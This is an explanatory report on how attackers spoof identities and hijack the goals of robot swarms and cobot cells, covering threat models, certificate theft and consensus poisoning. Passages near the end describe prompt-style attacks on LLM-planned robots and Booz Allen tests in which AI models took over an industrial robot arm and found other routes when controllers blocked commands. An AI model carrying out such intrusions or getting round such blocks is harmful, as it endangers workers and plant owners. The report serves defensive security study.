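# Identity spoofing and goal hijacking in robot swarms and cobot teams

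## How robot teams coordinate and why they trust messages

Robots in a team move according to the messages they exchange. A drone might change course because a neighbouring drone has transmitted its position, or a factory arm might start on a new part because a server has sent it an order. Someone who can send such messages under a false name, or alter them in transit, can steer the robots from a distance, sometimes while people are within their reach. The problem arises with both swarms and cobots. A swarm is a group of many robots that coordinate mainly by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without one robot directing all the others. A cobot, or collaborative robot, is an industrial robot, usually an arm, built to work near people without a fence.

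Suppose twelve drones are searching a hillside for a missing walker, and drone 7 drops out with an empty battery. A few minutes later, the other eleven receive radio messages carrying the number 7 and a position over a wooded gully to the east, so they shift west to cover the rest of the hill. But the messages come from a stranger's drone that has joined under drone 7's number and is not searching, so nobody is looking in the gully. Sending messages under an identity that is not the sender's own is called identity spoofing, or impersonation. *Group Authentication for Drone Swarms* (2021) describes a safeguard that this swarm lacks, in which designated "guard drones" check a newcomer's credentials before it may communicate with the other members.

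Karachristou and Clark's *Impact of security on safety* uses a welding cell as its worked example. A worker places a metal part on a loading station, and a cobot carries it to the welder and returns the finished piece to the station. If the cell receives its job orders from a production server, an attacker on the factory network could intercept the next order and substitute a different task before passing it on. The arm would then move along a path that the worker does not expect. This is a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone reads, blocks or changes messages between two parties while posing to each as the other. The result is goal hijacking, which means changing a robot's objective, or the order of its tasks, without its operator's consent.

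In both cases a robot acts on a message without checking who sent it, whether anyone altered it, or whether the sender was authorized to send it. Engineers in both fields have long built systems this way. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes security in swarm robotics as largely an afterthought. On the factory side, MeriTalk reported that February 2026 guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA said many operators still run old industrial protocols without basic authentication or integrity checks, although secure versions have existed for more than two decades.

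### How a swarm reaches a decision

Most planning methods for robot teams rely on some kind of vote, according to Robohub's *Security for multirobot systems* (2017). Each robot makes a recommendation based on what it observes nearby, and the method combines the recommendations into one decision. The simplest version, called the best-of-n problem, is a choice among a fixed number of options, such as which of three sites to inspect.

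Where the swarm needs a number rather than a choice, the robots can average. Consensus is a procedure by which robots reach a common value, such as a heading, by repeatedly combining their neighbours' values. In its plainest form, each robot $i$ replaces its value $x_i$ with the mean of that value and the values it has just received from its $n_i$ neighbours:

$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i + \sum_{j} x_j}{n_i + 1}$$

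As long as the network stays connected, the estimates converge. Zakir and colleagues use a task of this general kind, in which robots wander over black and white floor tiles and must agree on the share of white ones (the truth is 25 per cent). Their swarm combines estimates through a shared ledger instead of the formula above, but the formula makes the weakness easy to see. A robot with an estimate of 26 that receives 24, 25 and 0 moves to 18.75. If the robot that sent the 0 keeps sending it every round, the averaging eventually pulls the whole group to 0, however many robots measured correctly. Zakir and colleagues included such robots in their tests and call them "Byzantine", the field's word for any member that departs from its specification, whether through a fault or through malice.

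A third way to coordinate is to divide up an area. Robohub explains that in this "coverage" problem, a robot's vote is its report of its own position, which the others use to work out where they should be. A common rule is that each robot takes the ground nearer to it than to any other robot and moves to the middle of that ground. Three drones on a 900-metre strip will settle at 150, 450 and 750 metres, each covering 300 metres. If the drone at 750 metres exists only as a stream of false messages, the rule keeps the two real drones where they are and the last 300 metres go unwatched.

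When drone 4 in such a swarm takes a satellite fix, it broadcasts its position in a short message with the identity number 4 and the time. Every receiver in range can pick up the message, including any that belong to outsiders. Drone 5 reads the identity number and updates drone 4's position in its table of neighbours. It then recomputes the border between the two drones' patches of ground and flies to the new centre of its own patch. Unless someone has added a check, only the identity number ties the position to drone 4, and any transmitter that uses the same message format can send that number.

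Drone 5 often has no independent way to check what it is told. Swarm robots tend to have short radio range (13 centimetres for the small robots in the simulations of Zakir and colleagues), so a robot learns about the far side of the group through other members. Zakir and colleagues also expect "open" swarms, in which robots from different owners join and leave during the work, and they point out that such swarms have no built-in way to verify a newcomer before admitting it.

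### How a cobot cell receives its work

A cobot cell looks more orderly than a swarm because it has a hierarchy. At the bottom is the arm, which ends in a tool such as a gripper or a welding torch. Beside it stands the controller, a cabinet of several computers. In the ABB model that Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues used as their reference in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), the main computer interprets the task program and plans the path, while a separate axis computer reads the joint sensors and drives the motors. The cabinet also holds the panel board, which is the safety controller. It consists mostly of relays and fixed circuits that block the robot when a dangerous condition occurs, and the user cannot reprogram it. It carries safety functions, the parts of the control system that protect people from injury, such as a speed limit or protective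 stop.

A worker operates the arm through the teach pendant, a hand-held unit like a rugged tablet with a joystick and an emergency stop. The arm follows the pendant in manual mode and runs stored programs unattended in automatic mode. The ABB arm in that study works inside a cage, so it is not a cobot, but Quarta and colleagues found the same basic controller architecture across the leading vendors. The welding cell that Karachristou and Clark describe likewise has an arm, a main computer, a pendant and a connection to the internal network.

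In *Attacks on Smart Manufacturing Systems*, Maggi and Pogliani studied a teaching line in Milan that makes toy mobile phones at seven stations, one of which is a robot arm. In the usual arrangement, business software at the top records customer orders. Below it, the production server, which engineers call a manufacturing execution system, stores the recipes for each product. It sends instructions over the factory network to small industrial computers at the stations, which operate the machines.

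The most important message here is the job order, a unit of scheduled work that one system dispatches and another executes. VDMA's *OPC UA for Machinery* (2024), a specification from the German engineering industry association, defines a format and rules for job orders within OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between machines of different makers. The underlying definition, the OPC Foundation's *ISA95JobOrderDataType*, requires only an identification for each order; start time, priority, parameters, equipment and material are optional. When several orders are ready to run, the one with the earliest start time goes first, and if the times are equal, the one with the highest priority number does. If two orders are set for ten o'clock at priorities 5 and 8, changing the 5 to a 9 reverses their sequence, even though the robot's program is unchanged and both orders are still legitimate work.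 OPC UA itself provides for encryption, authentication and authorisation, so the weakness is in installations that omit this protection or lose it somewhere along the message's path.

An order passes through several stages, each of which takes its input from the one before. When an operator starts an order, the production server looks up the recipe in its database and turns each step into a parameter value, which is sent over the network to a station. If the station is a robot, the controller runs the matching task program, the main computer calculates a trajectory, and the axis computer converts the trajectory into motor current. On the Milan line, the value 2 was the instruction to drill the lower right part of the phone case. Trend Micro's *Experimental analysis of smart factories Part 4* describes an experiment in which researchers changed the 2 to a 1 in the database. The operator ran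 the recipe as usual, and the drill made its hole in the wrong place. The production server could not authenticate the database or check whether a record was intact.

The researchers tested one product on one laboratory line and started with access to the database, which a real attacker would first have to gain. They also changed a stored value rather than a message in transit. But the effect on the drill is the same, and Maggi and Pogliani also found that traffic between the production server, the station computers and the operator screens was unencrypted.

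### What a robot would have to check

An identity is the name or number a system uses to tell devices apart, such as "drone 7" or the serial number of an arm. By itself, it is only a claim. Authentication means checking that a message came from its claimed sender, or that a device is the one it claims to be. On the hillside, it would mean requiring the returning drone 7 to give proof that only the real drone 7 could supply.

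Integrity means that the content has not changed since the sender finished it. If the production server sends a 2, the drill station either receives a 2 or can detect the change. A message can come from the right sender with its content intact and still be dangerous because it is old. For example, an attacker could record a genuine "resume" command that the production server sends to an arm in the morning, then replay it in the afternoon while a technician is leaning into the cell. The replayed command lacks freshness, the property of belonging to the present exchange. Senders usually supply freshness by including a counter, a time stamp, or a random number that the receiver has just issued, and the receiver has to check it.

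Authorisation is deciding what an authenticated sender is allowed to do. Karachristou and Clark separate the cobot's operator from its developer, who may also update and reprogram the machine. An operator's genuine login should let them start a weld but not rewrite the welding program. In many designs, however, the robot accepts any command from any device on the network. Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues (2018) observed in *Robot Hazards* that the internal networks linking a robot's sensors, motors and controller often lacked even simple authentication, so anyone with physical access could potentially disrupt the robot.

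Robots can use cryptography to check where a message came from. In one method, the sender and receiver share a secret number, called a key. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match. This is quick, which suits small robots, but anyone who holds the key can produce valid codes. If twenty drones share one key, they can confirm that one of them sent a message, but not which one, so drone 3 could pass as drone 7.

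Public-key methods give each robot two linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can share with anyone. The robot computes a digital signature from the message and its private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the message has changed. A signature therefore provides both authentication and integrity. It provides freshness only if the signed message includes a counter or time that the receiver also checks, and it does not establish authorisation.

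A robot can learn whose public key it has from a certificate, a statement that binds a device's identity to a public key and is signed by an authority all the robots accept in advance. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) assumes that a trusted central authority issues an identity to every robot at deployment, and that the robots use these identities to sign what they send and verify what they receive. With these identities in place, the paper rules out Sybil attacks, in which one attacker presents many false identities to gain more influence than one member should have. It still allows for insiders, attackers who control a robot that holds valid credentials, and it counts any robot whose keys the adversary has obtained as the adversary's. Stephanie Gil, one of the MIT researchers in Robohub's account, noted that a swarm may have no central key authority that anyone can secure, and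 that handing out keys becomes much harder when members keep arriving and leaving.

### False identities, false sensor readings, jamming and faults

Several other problems in a robot team can look much the same, and signatures do not prevent some of them. The most important is sensor spoofing, in which an attacker feeds false physical signals to a robot's sensors. Satellite positioning is the standard example because its signals are weak and openly broadcast. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, warn that an error planted in one drone this way can spread to others through their coordination. If false satellite signals shift drone 4's fix by 200 metres, it sends the wrong position under its own identity in a fresh, correctly signed message. The signature cannot reveal the error, which arose before the message was created. To find it, the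 swarm needs a second source of information. Wang and colleagues propose comparing the reported positions with distances that the drones measure between themselves.

Jamming is a cruder attack that fills the radio channel with noise so that messages do not get through. No robot receives false information, so Karachristou and Clark classify jamming as denial of service rather than spoofing. An attacker can combine the two, though, by silencing the real drone 7 so that an impostor can take its place.

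Goal hijacking also differs from malfunction. In 1979 a parts-retrieval arm at a Ford casting plant in Michigan struck and killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker who had climbed up to count parts by hand. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues recount that no fence or alarm protected him and that the machine kept working afterwards. It was doing its assigned job, and nobody had interfered with it. Safety engineering developed around such accidents, in which the task is legitimate and the danger comes from a fault or a missing barrier. An attacker can change the odds by waiting for the worst moment, trying again after a failure, and keeping each change small enough to look normal.

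Faults and attacks can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The term "Byzantine" deliberately covers both, which may be enough when the goal is only to limit a bad member's influence on the swarm, but anyone investigating afterwards needs to know which occurred. If a priority changes from 5 to 9, the robot arm follows the same path whether a planner mistyped the number or an intruder raised it, and only a trustworthy record of who made the change can show which happened.

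## Threat models: who attacks, from where and with what access

A threat model describes who might attack a system, from what position, with what access, and what could then go wrong. The stranger who joined the hillside search as drone 7 needed a drone, a radio and the right message format, while someone changing a job order on its way to the welding cell would need access to the factory network. Designers need a threat model because a defence that stops one attacker can be useless against another. Signed messages would keep the stranger out of the search, but not someone who had found the real drone 7 and copied its private key.

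Work on security protocols often starts from the Dolev-Yao model, which Karachristou and Clark count among the first and most commonly used. In this model, the attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, alter and invent messages, limited only by not having the keys. This is a useful worst case for checking a protocol, but it fits real attacks on robots poorly. Few people could control every radio link in a swarm spread across a hillside, and the model covers only messages, so it leaves out false satellite signals and physical access to a robot.

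For cobots, Karachristou and Clark consider current employees the hardest attackers to account for, because employees can touch the machine and understand how it works. Former employees, competitors and people with a grievance against the company follow. They place an attacker who can listen to the radio traffic within 15 metres and one who can transmit within 150, though a directional antenna extends both distances. A network attacker may be much further away, but cobots are typically on a local network, not the internet. The other factors are the attacker's resources and goals, and whether the attacker can send data to the system, see its data, run commands on it or corrupt what it stores.

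### Six positions an attacker can hold

The table covers similar questions for each of six positions from which someone could attack a robot team. It assumes that any cryptography the robots use is itself sound.

| Position | Read | Send | Block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider in radio range | Unencrypted broadcasts; the timing of encrypted ones | Forgeries and replays, which work if receivers do not check them | Yes, by jamming | Not in the air, but can jam a message and send a substitute |
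| Machine on the same network | Broadcasts and any data that devices give out without a login | Commands to every device it can reach | Yes, by flooding a device with traffic | Settings and files on unprotected devices |
| Party on the message path | All unencrypted traffic between the two ends | Messages in the name of either end, if neither authenticates the other | Yes, one chosen message at a time | Anything without a signature or code to protect it |
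| Owner of stolen credentials | Whatever the account or key opens | Messages that pass authentication | Sometimes, by locking out the real user | Whatever the real user may change |
| Controller of a captured robot | Everything the robot receives and stores, including shared keys | False reports with a valid signature | Messages it should pass on to others | Its own behaviour, and unsigned messages it relays |
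| Supplier, or an intruder at the supplier | Potentially all data the product handles | Updates that the robots accept as genuine | Yes, by disabling a function or withholding a repair | The software itself, before the owner installs any defence |

Authentication makes a large difference in the first three rows. If every receiver checks a signature and a counter, an outsider's forgeries and replays fail, and receivers can detect when a party on the message path changes a 2 to a 1. Authentication does not prevent blocking, however. When drone 4 falls silent, its neighbours must either keep its last position in their tables or close the gap, and an attacker who times the silence can exploit either rule.

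In the other three rows, the attacker's messages pass any signature check, so defenders have to limit what each sender may do or check a message's content against other evidence. Swarms are particularly exposed to captured robots because their members work outdoors, often out of sight, and one may land where an attacker can reach it. In a factory, the comparable threat is more likely to be an employee with a login.

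Attackers can also move from one row to another. Anyone who buys a robot and opens it up has, in effect, captured it. If its credentials also work on other robots, the buyer now holds stolen credentials for a fleet. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how a researcher used the certificate from one Shark vacuum cleaner to command a second that he also owned. The maker has since fixed the flaw. The vacuum cleaners did authenticate their messages, but the fault lay in authorisation, because the certificate permitted far more than one household's cleaner should be able to do.

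### STRIDE and the welding cell

Designers need more than a list of attacker positions to find the threats to a particular system. Many engineers use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced in 1999 to help software developers recognise attacks. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each violates a property that a secure system should have.

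In guidance hosted by the University of York, Karachristou and Clark apply STRIDE to the welding cell, which they modelled on one at the manufacturer Teconnex. They begin with a diagram of the cell and a list of requirements. One requirement, which would be unusual for an office computer, is that security measures must not compromise the robot's speed, reliability or reaction times.

The next step is to identify the actors, meaning the people or systems that come into contact with the cobot. The only actor in the real cell is the operator, but the example also includes the developer so that it covers other workplaces.

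The assets that need protection include data, such as sensor readings, software and logs, and the robot's behaviour. The robot must not hurt people or damage itself, outsiders must not control its motors, and nobody without authorisation may interrupt its tasks. Goal hijacking violates the last of these requirements. The cell must also stay available, which means that the robot answers commands in reasonable time and sensor data arrive promptly.

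Entry points are where outsiders can reach the system, and each brings its own threats. The teach pendant is the normal source of commands, so a device that passes for the pendant can start the robot. An attacker on the local network can flood the robot with commands or intercept commands sent to it. USB and memory-card ports often lack any validation, according to Karachristou and Clark, so a person standing beside the cell could use them to change the configuration or control the robot's joints. Sensors are also entry points, because someone can replace one or imitate its signature. The threats fall into the six categories as follows.

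| Category | Property at stake | Threats in the welding cell |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone poses as a user or administrator, or a false device stands in for a sensor, a motor or the pendant |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters the robot's state, files or permissions, or replaces an unsigned start-up image |
| Repudiation | Proof of who did what | Someone deletes logs, suppresses alarms or makes changes too small to notice |
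| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone listens to traffic or copies unencrypted logs |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone jams communications, cuts the power or triggers the emergency stop |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Someone changes user permissions or finds a password written into the software |

The full list has 53 threats, only five of them under spoofing. One is accidental misconfiguration by a user, which is not an attack. The sorting is also loose. Karachristou and Clark put the interception and modification of motor commands under denial of service, although most readers would look for a man-in-the-middle attack under tampering. This hardly matters as long as the threat appears somewhere, because the categories exist to remind the designer of possible threats.

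Repudiation deserves more attention than it usually gets in robotics. An intruder who deletes the log removes the record needed to tell sabotage from a typing error. Suppressing an alarm is worse, because workers lose a warning as well as a record.

After listing the threats, the designer chooses a remedy for each and then repeats the analysis, because remedies can create new threats. A camera that recognises the operator's face strengthens authentication, but it also gives attackers a new entry point.

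STRIDE includes no measure of likelihood or severity, so a stolen log file and a false pendant each count as one threat until somebody ranks them. It also handles insiders awkwardly. An analyst can record the capture of a drone as tampering, but the captured drone's false position reports carry valid signatures, so an analyst who examines only the messages will find nothing wrong with them.

### The same method for robots that plan with language models

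Some newer robots use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn instructions in ordinary language into a plan. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, April 2026) adapts STRIDE to such a robot. Its example is a ground vehicle that works with a nearby computer, called the edge server, and a language model that a third party runs in the cloud.

The threat model starts from the path data take through the system. An operator submits a task to the edge server. Software there combines the task with a description of the scene, the record of earlier steps and a set of safety rules, and sends the result to the language model. The model returns a plan, which another program on the server matches to the robot's skills and converts into commands. The server sends these to the robot by radio, and the robot sends back sensor readings.

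Nagaraja and colleagues then draw two trust boundaries, one around the edge server and one around the robot, where the designer can no longer assume that data are safe. Data cross these boundaries at six places: between the server and the operator, the language model, an external camera, outside information services and the robot, and between the robot and its physical surroundings. At each crossing, the analyst applies STRIDE to the data in transit and to whatever is at either end. Under the standard rules, data in transit are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, while spoofing applies only to the ends, because only they have identities to steal. Unlike the list for the welding cell, this analysis gives every threat a location, which helps show where to put a check.

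The second change is a broader definition of an attack. Besides conventional cyber attacks, Nagaraja and colleagues include adversarial attacks, which fool the software that interprets camera images, and conversational attacks, which use words to mislead the language model. They found that all three kinds converge on the same crossings. For example, the radio link between server and robot is exposed to a man-in-the-middle attack on commands and to manipulated sensor data on the way back, and it can also carry a written instruction that someone has placed in the robot's view. Encrypting the link would deal with the man-in-the-middle attack, but the written instruction would still get through.

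The analysis treats the language model as an untrusted adviser whose plans may be wrong or unsafe even without an attack. In one of the three attack chains it traces, the underlying weakness is that nothing independently checks what a plan means before the user's words become motor commands. This conclusion comes from analysing a design, with published attacks supporting each chain, so it shows where such a robot could fail but does not estimate how often.

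The threat model from Nagaraja and colleagues also omits much that matters for robot teams. It covers only one robot and excludes both attackers who start with privileged access and tampering with the language model's supply chain. A swarm would add a crossing, where one robot's output becomes another's input, for every pair of robots that communicate. Twelve drones that can all hear one another form 66 such pairs.

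In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks for programs that use language models to plan and act with some independence. Three of its categories closely match the subject of this report. Agent goal hijack covers attacks that redirect what an agent is trying to achieve. Identity and privilege abuse covers the misuse of an agent's credentials or of the rights that others have delegated to it. Insecure inter-agent communication covers forged, altered or intercepted messages between agents, including both a false drone 7 and a man in the middle. A swarm that averages headings by a fixed formula is not a program of this kind. The categories still describe what happens to it, but remedies that concern prompts and language models do not apply.

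### How exposed robots are

A database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them gives a rough idea of how many weaknesses attackers could exploit. The Robotic Hacking Community, which has links to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched it on 2 December 2026 and built it with help from the security firm VicOne. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

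Of 1,134 records the group assessed, an attacker could exploit 897, or 79 per cent, over a network or from nearby, for instance by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. The records also cover AI software, which runs on networks, so the 79 per cent figure is probably less informative about robots than it seems.

The group also reports figures for 255 records of flaws specific to robots. An attacker in the second row of the table of positions could exploit 167 of them (65.5 per cent) over a network, without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127, just under half, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. Some of the other 128 may have undocumented fixes. The group also judged that 81 flaws (32 per cent) could have serious effects on physical safety, but it stresses that this is its own assessment and not a count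 of proven attacks.

These are shares of flaws, not of robots. A single flaw may affect one laboratory model or a hundred thousand machines, and researchers tend to examine products they can buy and reach easily. A flaw that needs only network access is also harder to exploit in a factory that keeps its robots on a separate network. But the low share of confirmed fixes is serious for both cobots and drones, because a defender cannot count on a published flaw being fixed.

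### How much skill an attacker needs

Knowledge is one of the resources on Karachristou and Clark's list. The need for it long gave robots some protection, because an attacker had to understand unusual protocols and how a robot's parts fit together. *Cybersecurity AI*, a March 2026 study, tested whether an AI tool could supply that knowledge. The robotics security firm Alias Robotics had built the tool, an open-source agent that combines a language model with information about robot protocols, embedded systems and known exploits. For each consumer robot, the researchers gave the agent the product's name and access to the machine, but no documentation or earlier research.

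A contributor to the study, writing for the security firm IOActive (2026), concludes that the barrier of specialised knowledge "no longer exists". Tests on consumer robots cannot establish this for industrial ones. The tool's maker also took part in the study, and some of the expertise had moved into the tool. That does little to protect defenders, since anyone can download the tool.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large American consulting firm and government contractor, tested AI models as attackers of industrial equipment in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated test network built to resemble a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robot arm. ("OT" is operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment.) The firm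 told the models which network address ranges to work in but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems.

The models achieved all eight objectives. In the last test, they found the robot arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. The rules required the models to wait for human approval before any physical action, so a person had approved this movement. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control network. Townsend (2026) also reports this time in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*.

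Firewalls, separate network zones and monitoring tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first refused a stop command, and a local setting prevented a remote motor start in one run, but the models often found another way. They relied mostly on the devices' own protocols and on default passwords, which a skilled engineer could also have used. The models saved time, as a single run combined work that had previously taken several specialists days.

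Booz Allen has a commercial interest in such results. It sells protection for industrial and military equipment (*Cyber-Physical Defense Operations*), and in September 2026 it launched Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers (Booz Allen, 2026). The firm also built the test network and chose the objectives. Eight successes on that network are not enough to estimate the success rate in working factories, and an attacker with administrative control of an arm does not necessarily control its safety functions, which may sit in separate circuits. However, the tests show that current models can get from an office network to moving machinery with very little information at the start.

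Evidence from real intrusions is thinner. Pogorelec cites a May 2026 report by the industrial security firm Dragos on an attacker who used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible route to industrial equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

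Two episodes from the Booz Allen tests directly involved identity. In one, a model found that a gateway, a computer that connects the operators' screens to the equipment, already had authenticated sessions open with fourteen industrial devices. Anyone who controlled the gateway could send them commands without stealing more passwords, while showing the operators false readings. In the other, a model found that a protective relay, a device that cuts the power when it senses an electrical fault, was sending the same network request every second to a partner that never replied. The model identified the relay as critical to safety and worked out how to impersonate the missing partner.

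## How an attacker passes as a member of the team

A device that keeps calling a missing partner, like the relay in the Booz Allen test, gives a listener the chance to take that partner's place. Robot teams have similar weaknesses. A robot must join the team before the others act on its messages, and an attacker can exploit each of the several steps in joining.

When the real drone 7 returns to the hillside with a fresh battery, it first listens for the other drones' broadcasts, or sends its own, until they find each other. This step is called discovery. Neither side has proved its identity yet, and anyone with a receiver can learn from the same broadcasts which drone numbers are in use and which one has gone silent.

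Drone 7 then claims an identity by sending its number, perhaps with a certificate. Certificates are not secret, and anyone who has recorded one can send a copy, so the swarm needs to check that the newcomer holds the matching private key. To do this reliably, a member sends the newcomer a random number to sign. Without this check, an attacker can get in by sending only the number 7. If all twelve drones share one key, any of them can answer as drone 7. An attacker with a stolen copy of drone 7's own private key also passes, because the check only tests whether the newcomer has the key.

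The other drones then admit drone 7 by adding it to their tables of neighbours, and start to act on what it sends. The designer has to decide what a member may do. A searching drone must report its position and may need to vote on where to look next, but it has no reason to order another drone home. If every member may do everything, one wrong admission can give an attacker control of the whole swarm.

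The last step, continued membership, lasts for the rest of the flight. A check on arrival does not protect a message sent an hour later unless that message carries its own signature or code. Otherwise, once drone 7 has passed the check, another transmitter can send messages under its number. Even if every message is signed, drone 7 may crash on the far side of the hill, and whoever finds it can use its key until the swarm's owner revokes that key.

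### Identities that receivers cannot verify

Many civil drones broadcast their identity. The US Federal Aviation Administration's Remote ID rule, which took effect in 2021, requires most registered drones to do so from take-off to shutdown. The broadcast contains a serial number or a temporary session number, the drone's position, height and speed, the location of the control station and the time. Police and the public nearby can receive it on ordinary wireless devices.

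The rule does not require drones to sign these broadcasts. The main technical standard, ASTM F3411, has an optional message for authentication data, and in 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published formats for putting signed data in it (RFC 9575). But because signing is optional, a receiver cannot reject a broadcast as a forgery just because it is unsigned. A transmitter on the ground can report a drone that does not exist, and a drone in the air can broadcast another drone's serial number.

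Remote ID is meant to identify drones to outsiders, not to admit them to a swarm, but a swarm that used the broadcasts to track its neighbours would inherit the weakness. False identities also make it harder to find whoever is responsible for a drone, and the authorities have few other means of control. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) notes that manufacturers usually load fixed no-fly zones into drones in advance, but that there are few ways to enforce a temporary restriction, such as one over a large crowd, if a user or attacker ignores it.

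A missing check can also expose a robot's controls. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports three flaws that Spanish researchers found in the controller app of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. One let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it, watch its cameras and trigger its emergency stop without a login. Another let a modified app join a live session unnoticed, alongside the real operator. A stronger check at the start of the session would not help against this unless the robot also checked who joined later. Spain's national cybersecurity agency listed no solution for any of the flaws.

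### A stolen certificate

If a team checks the identity of its robots, an attacker can try to pass the check with another robot's credentials. *Securing UAV Communications by Fusing Cross-Layer Fingerprints* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases its threat model on this attack. In the system it describes, a drone asks to join by sending its ID and certificate to a ground control station, the computer an operator uses to manage the drones. If the station accepts these credentials, the drone starts sending it location, altitude and other sensor readings.

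In this scenario, the attacker has already obtained the certificate of an authorised drone. The attacker sends the certificate from an unregistered drone, which may be a completely different model, and the station lets that drone onto the network. Huang and colleagues warn that the impostor can then reach other resources on the network or disturb the coordination of a swarm.

A certificate alone should not be enough, since a sound check also requires proof that the sender holds the private key. Huang and colleagues do not distinguish between the certificate and the key, so their attacker must either have the key too or face a station that does not check for it. They assume the theft and do not carry it out, but they give reasons to take it seriously: drones have little computing power for protecting credentials, lack physical isolation, and use Wi-Fi and command protocols with known security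 flaws.

If the real drone is still flying while the impostor transmits, the station receives two sets of readings under one identity, which should alert the operator. The attacker would do better to wait until the real drone has landed, or to jam it. Huang and colleagues propose that the station also compare the newcomer's radio signal and sensor readings with those of the real drone, because copying a certificate does not copy the hardware.

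### When a valid certificate permits too much

A researcher who publishes as tokay0 took apart his own Shark vacuum cleaner and extracted its certificate through a debugging connection, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026). The vacuum used the certificate to log in to a messaging service on Amazon Web Services, the cloud platform through which owners control their machines remotely.

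Malwarebytes compares the arrangement to private inboxes. Each vacuum should be able to use only its own, but tokay0 could use his certificate to send commands to the inboxes of other vacuums in the same cloud region, one of the geographical areas into which Amazon divides its data centres. A program on the receiving vacuum then ran the commands. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that tokay0 used the certificate from one model to take control of another model he had also bought and watch its camera feed.

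The service required proof that the sender held the key of one machine, A, and tokay0 did hold it, so he never had to pose as the other machine, B, or as the manufacturer. The failure was in authorisation, because the service did not check whether A was allowed to write to B's inbox. Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester quoted in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), describes this as a common design mistake, in which a system gives wide trust to any device that has proved its identity. A rule confining A to its own inbox would have stopped the attack. Longer keys or stronger signatures would have made no difference, because A's signature was genuine.

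For vacuum B, however, the effect was much like impersonation. The command came through the manufacturer's cloud service, the normal route for legitimate commands, and B carried it out.

Tokay0 also watched one cloud region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers. Of these, 673,816, or 44 per cent, sent a reply associated with the command feature. He did not break into these devices, and he ran commands only on vacuums he owned. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) reports that the 673,816 "appeared vulnerable", but a reply suggests only that a vacuum had the feature an attacker would need, not that an attack on it would have succeeded.

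The replies are also little help in estimating how many certificates had excessive permissions. CyberInsider notes that another Shark vacuum, on older firmware (the software built into a device), had stricter permissions. But an attacker needed only one overly permissive certificate to send commands to many machines, including those whose certificates were restricted.

Tokay0 reported the flaw to the manufacturer, SharkNinja, on 1 March 2026. He published it on 13 July, after the company missed a completion date it had promised him, and SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July. The fix changed permissions in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

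A similar mistake had come to light in February. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller and gained access to other people's machines. Tom's Hardware reports that an authorisation flaw, which DJI fixed within weeks, exposed roughly 6,700 vacuums.

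Vacuum cleaners in separate homes do not coordinate, so taking over one does not mislead the others the way a false drone 7 misleads a swarm. The permission problem still applies to any company that manages drones or cobots through a shared messaging service. If one robot's certificate allows messages to the whole fleet, an attacker needs to open only the most accessible robot.

### A captured robot that remains a member

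Tight permissions offer less protection when a robot misuses rights that it needs for its work. A swarm member must be able to report data to its neighbours, and those data may be false. In *Decentralized Robot Swarm Clustering*, a paper for the 2022 Workshop on the Algorithmic Foundations of Robotics, Gandhe and Otte measured how far such a robot can disrupt a swarm that is dividing itself into groups. In their "masquerade attack", a genuine member that someone has tampered with before deployment, or has captured and returned, sends false data under its own identity.

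The swarm had 25 Kilobots, cheap robots 33 millimetres across that communicate by infrared up to 100 millimetres away. They could measure the distance to their neighbours but did not know their own positions. Their task was to group themselves by proximity, as a swarm might do before splitting into search parties. Gandhe and Otte generated 15 layouts, each with three clumps of robots, and made one to three randomly chosen robots malicious. They ran the tests in simulation and on real Kilobots, using two grouping methods.

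One method, adapted from the DBSCAN algorithm, uses the consensus averaging described earlier. Robots with enough close neighbours start with random numbers, and each group should settle on its own number, which becomes its label. Malicious robots in different groups can attack this method by repeatedly broadcasting the same value, such as 0, so that the swarm treats separate groups as one.

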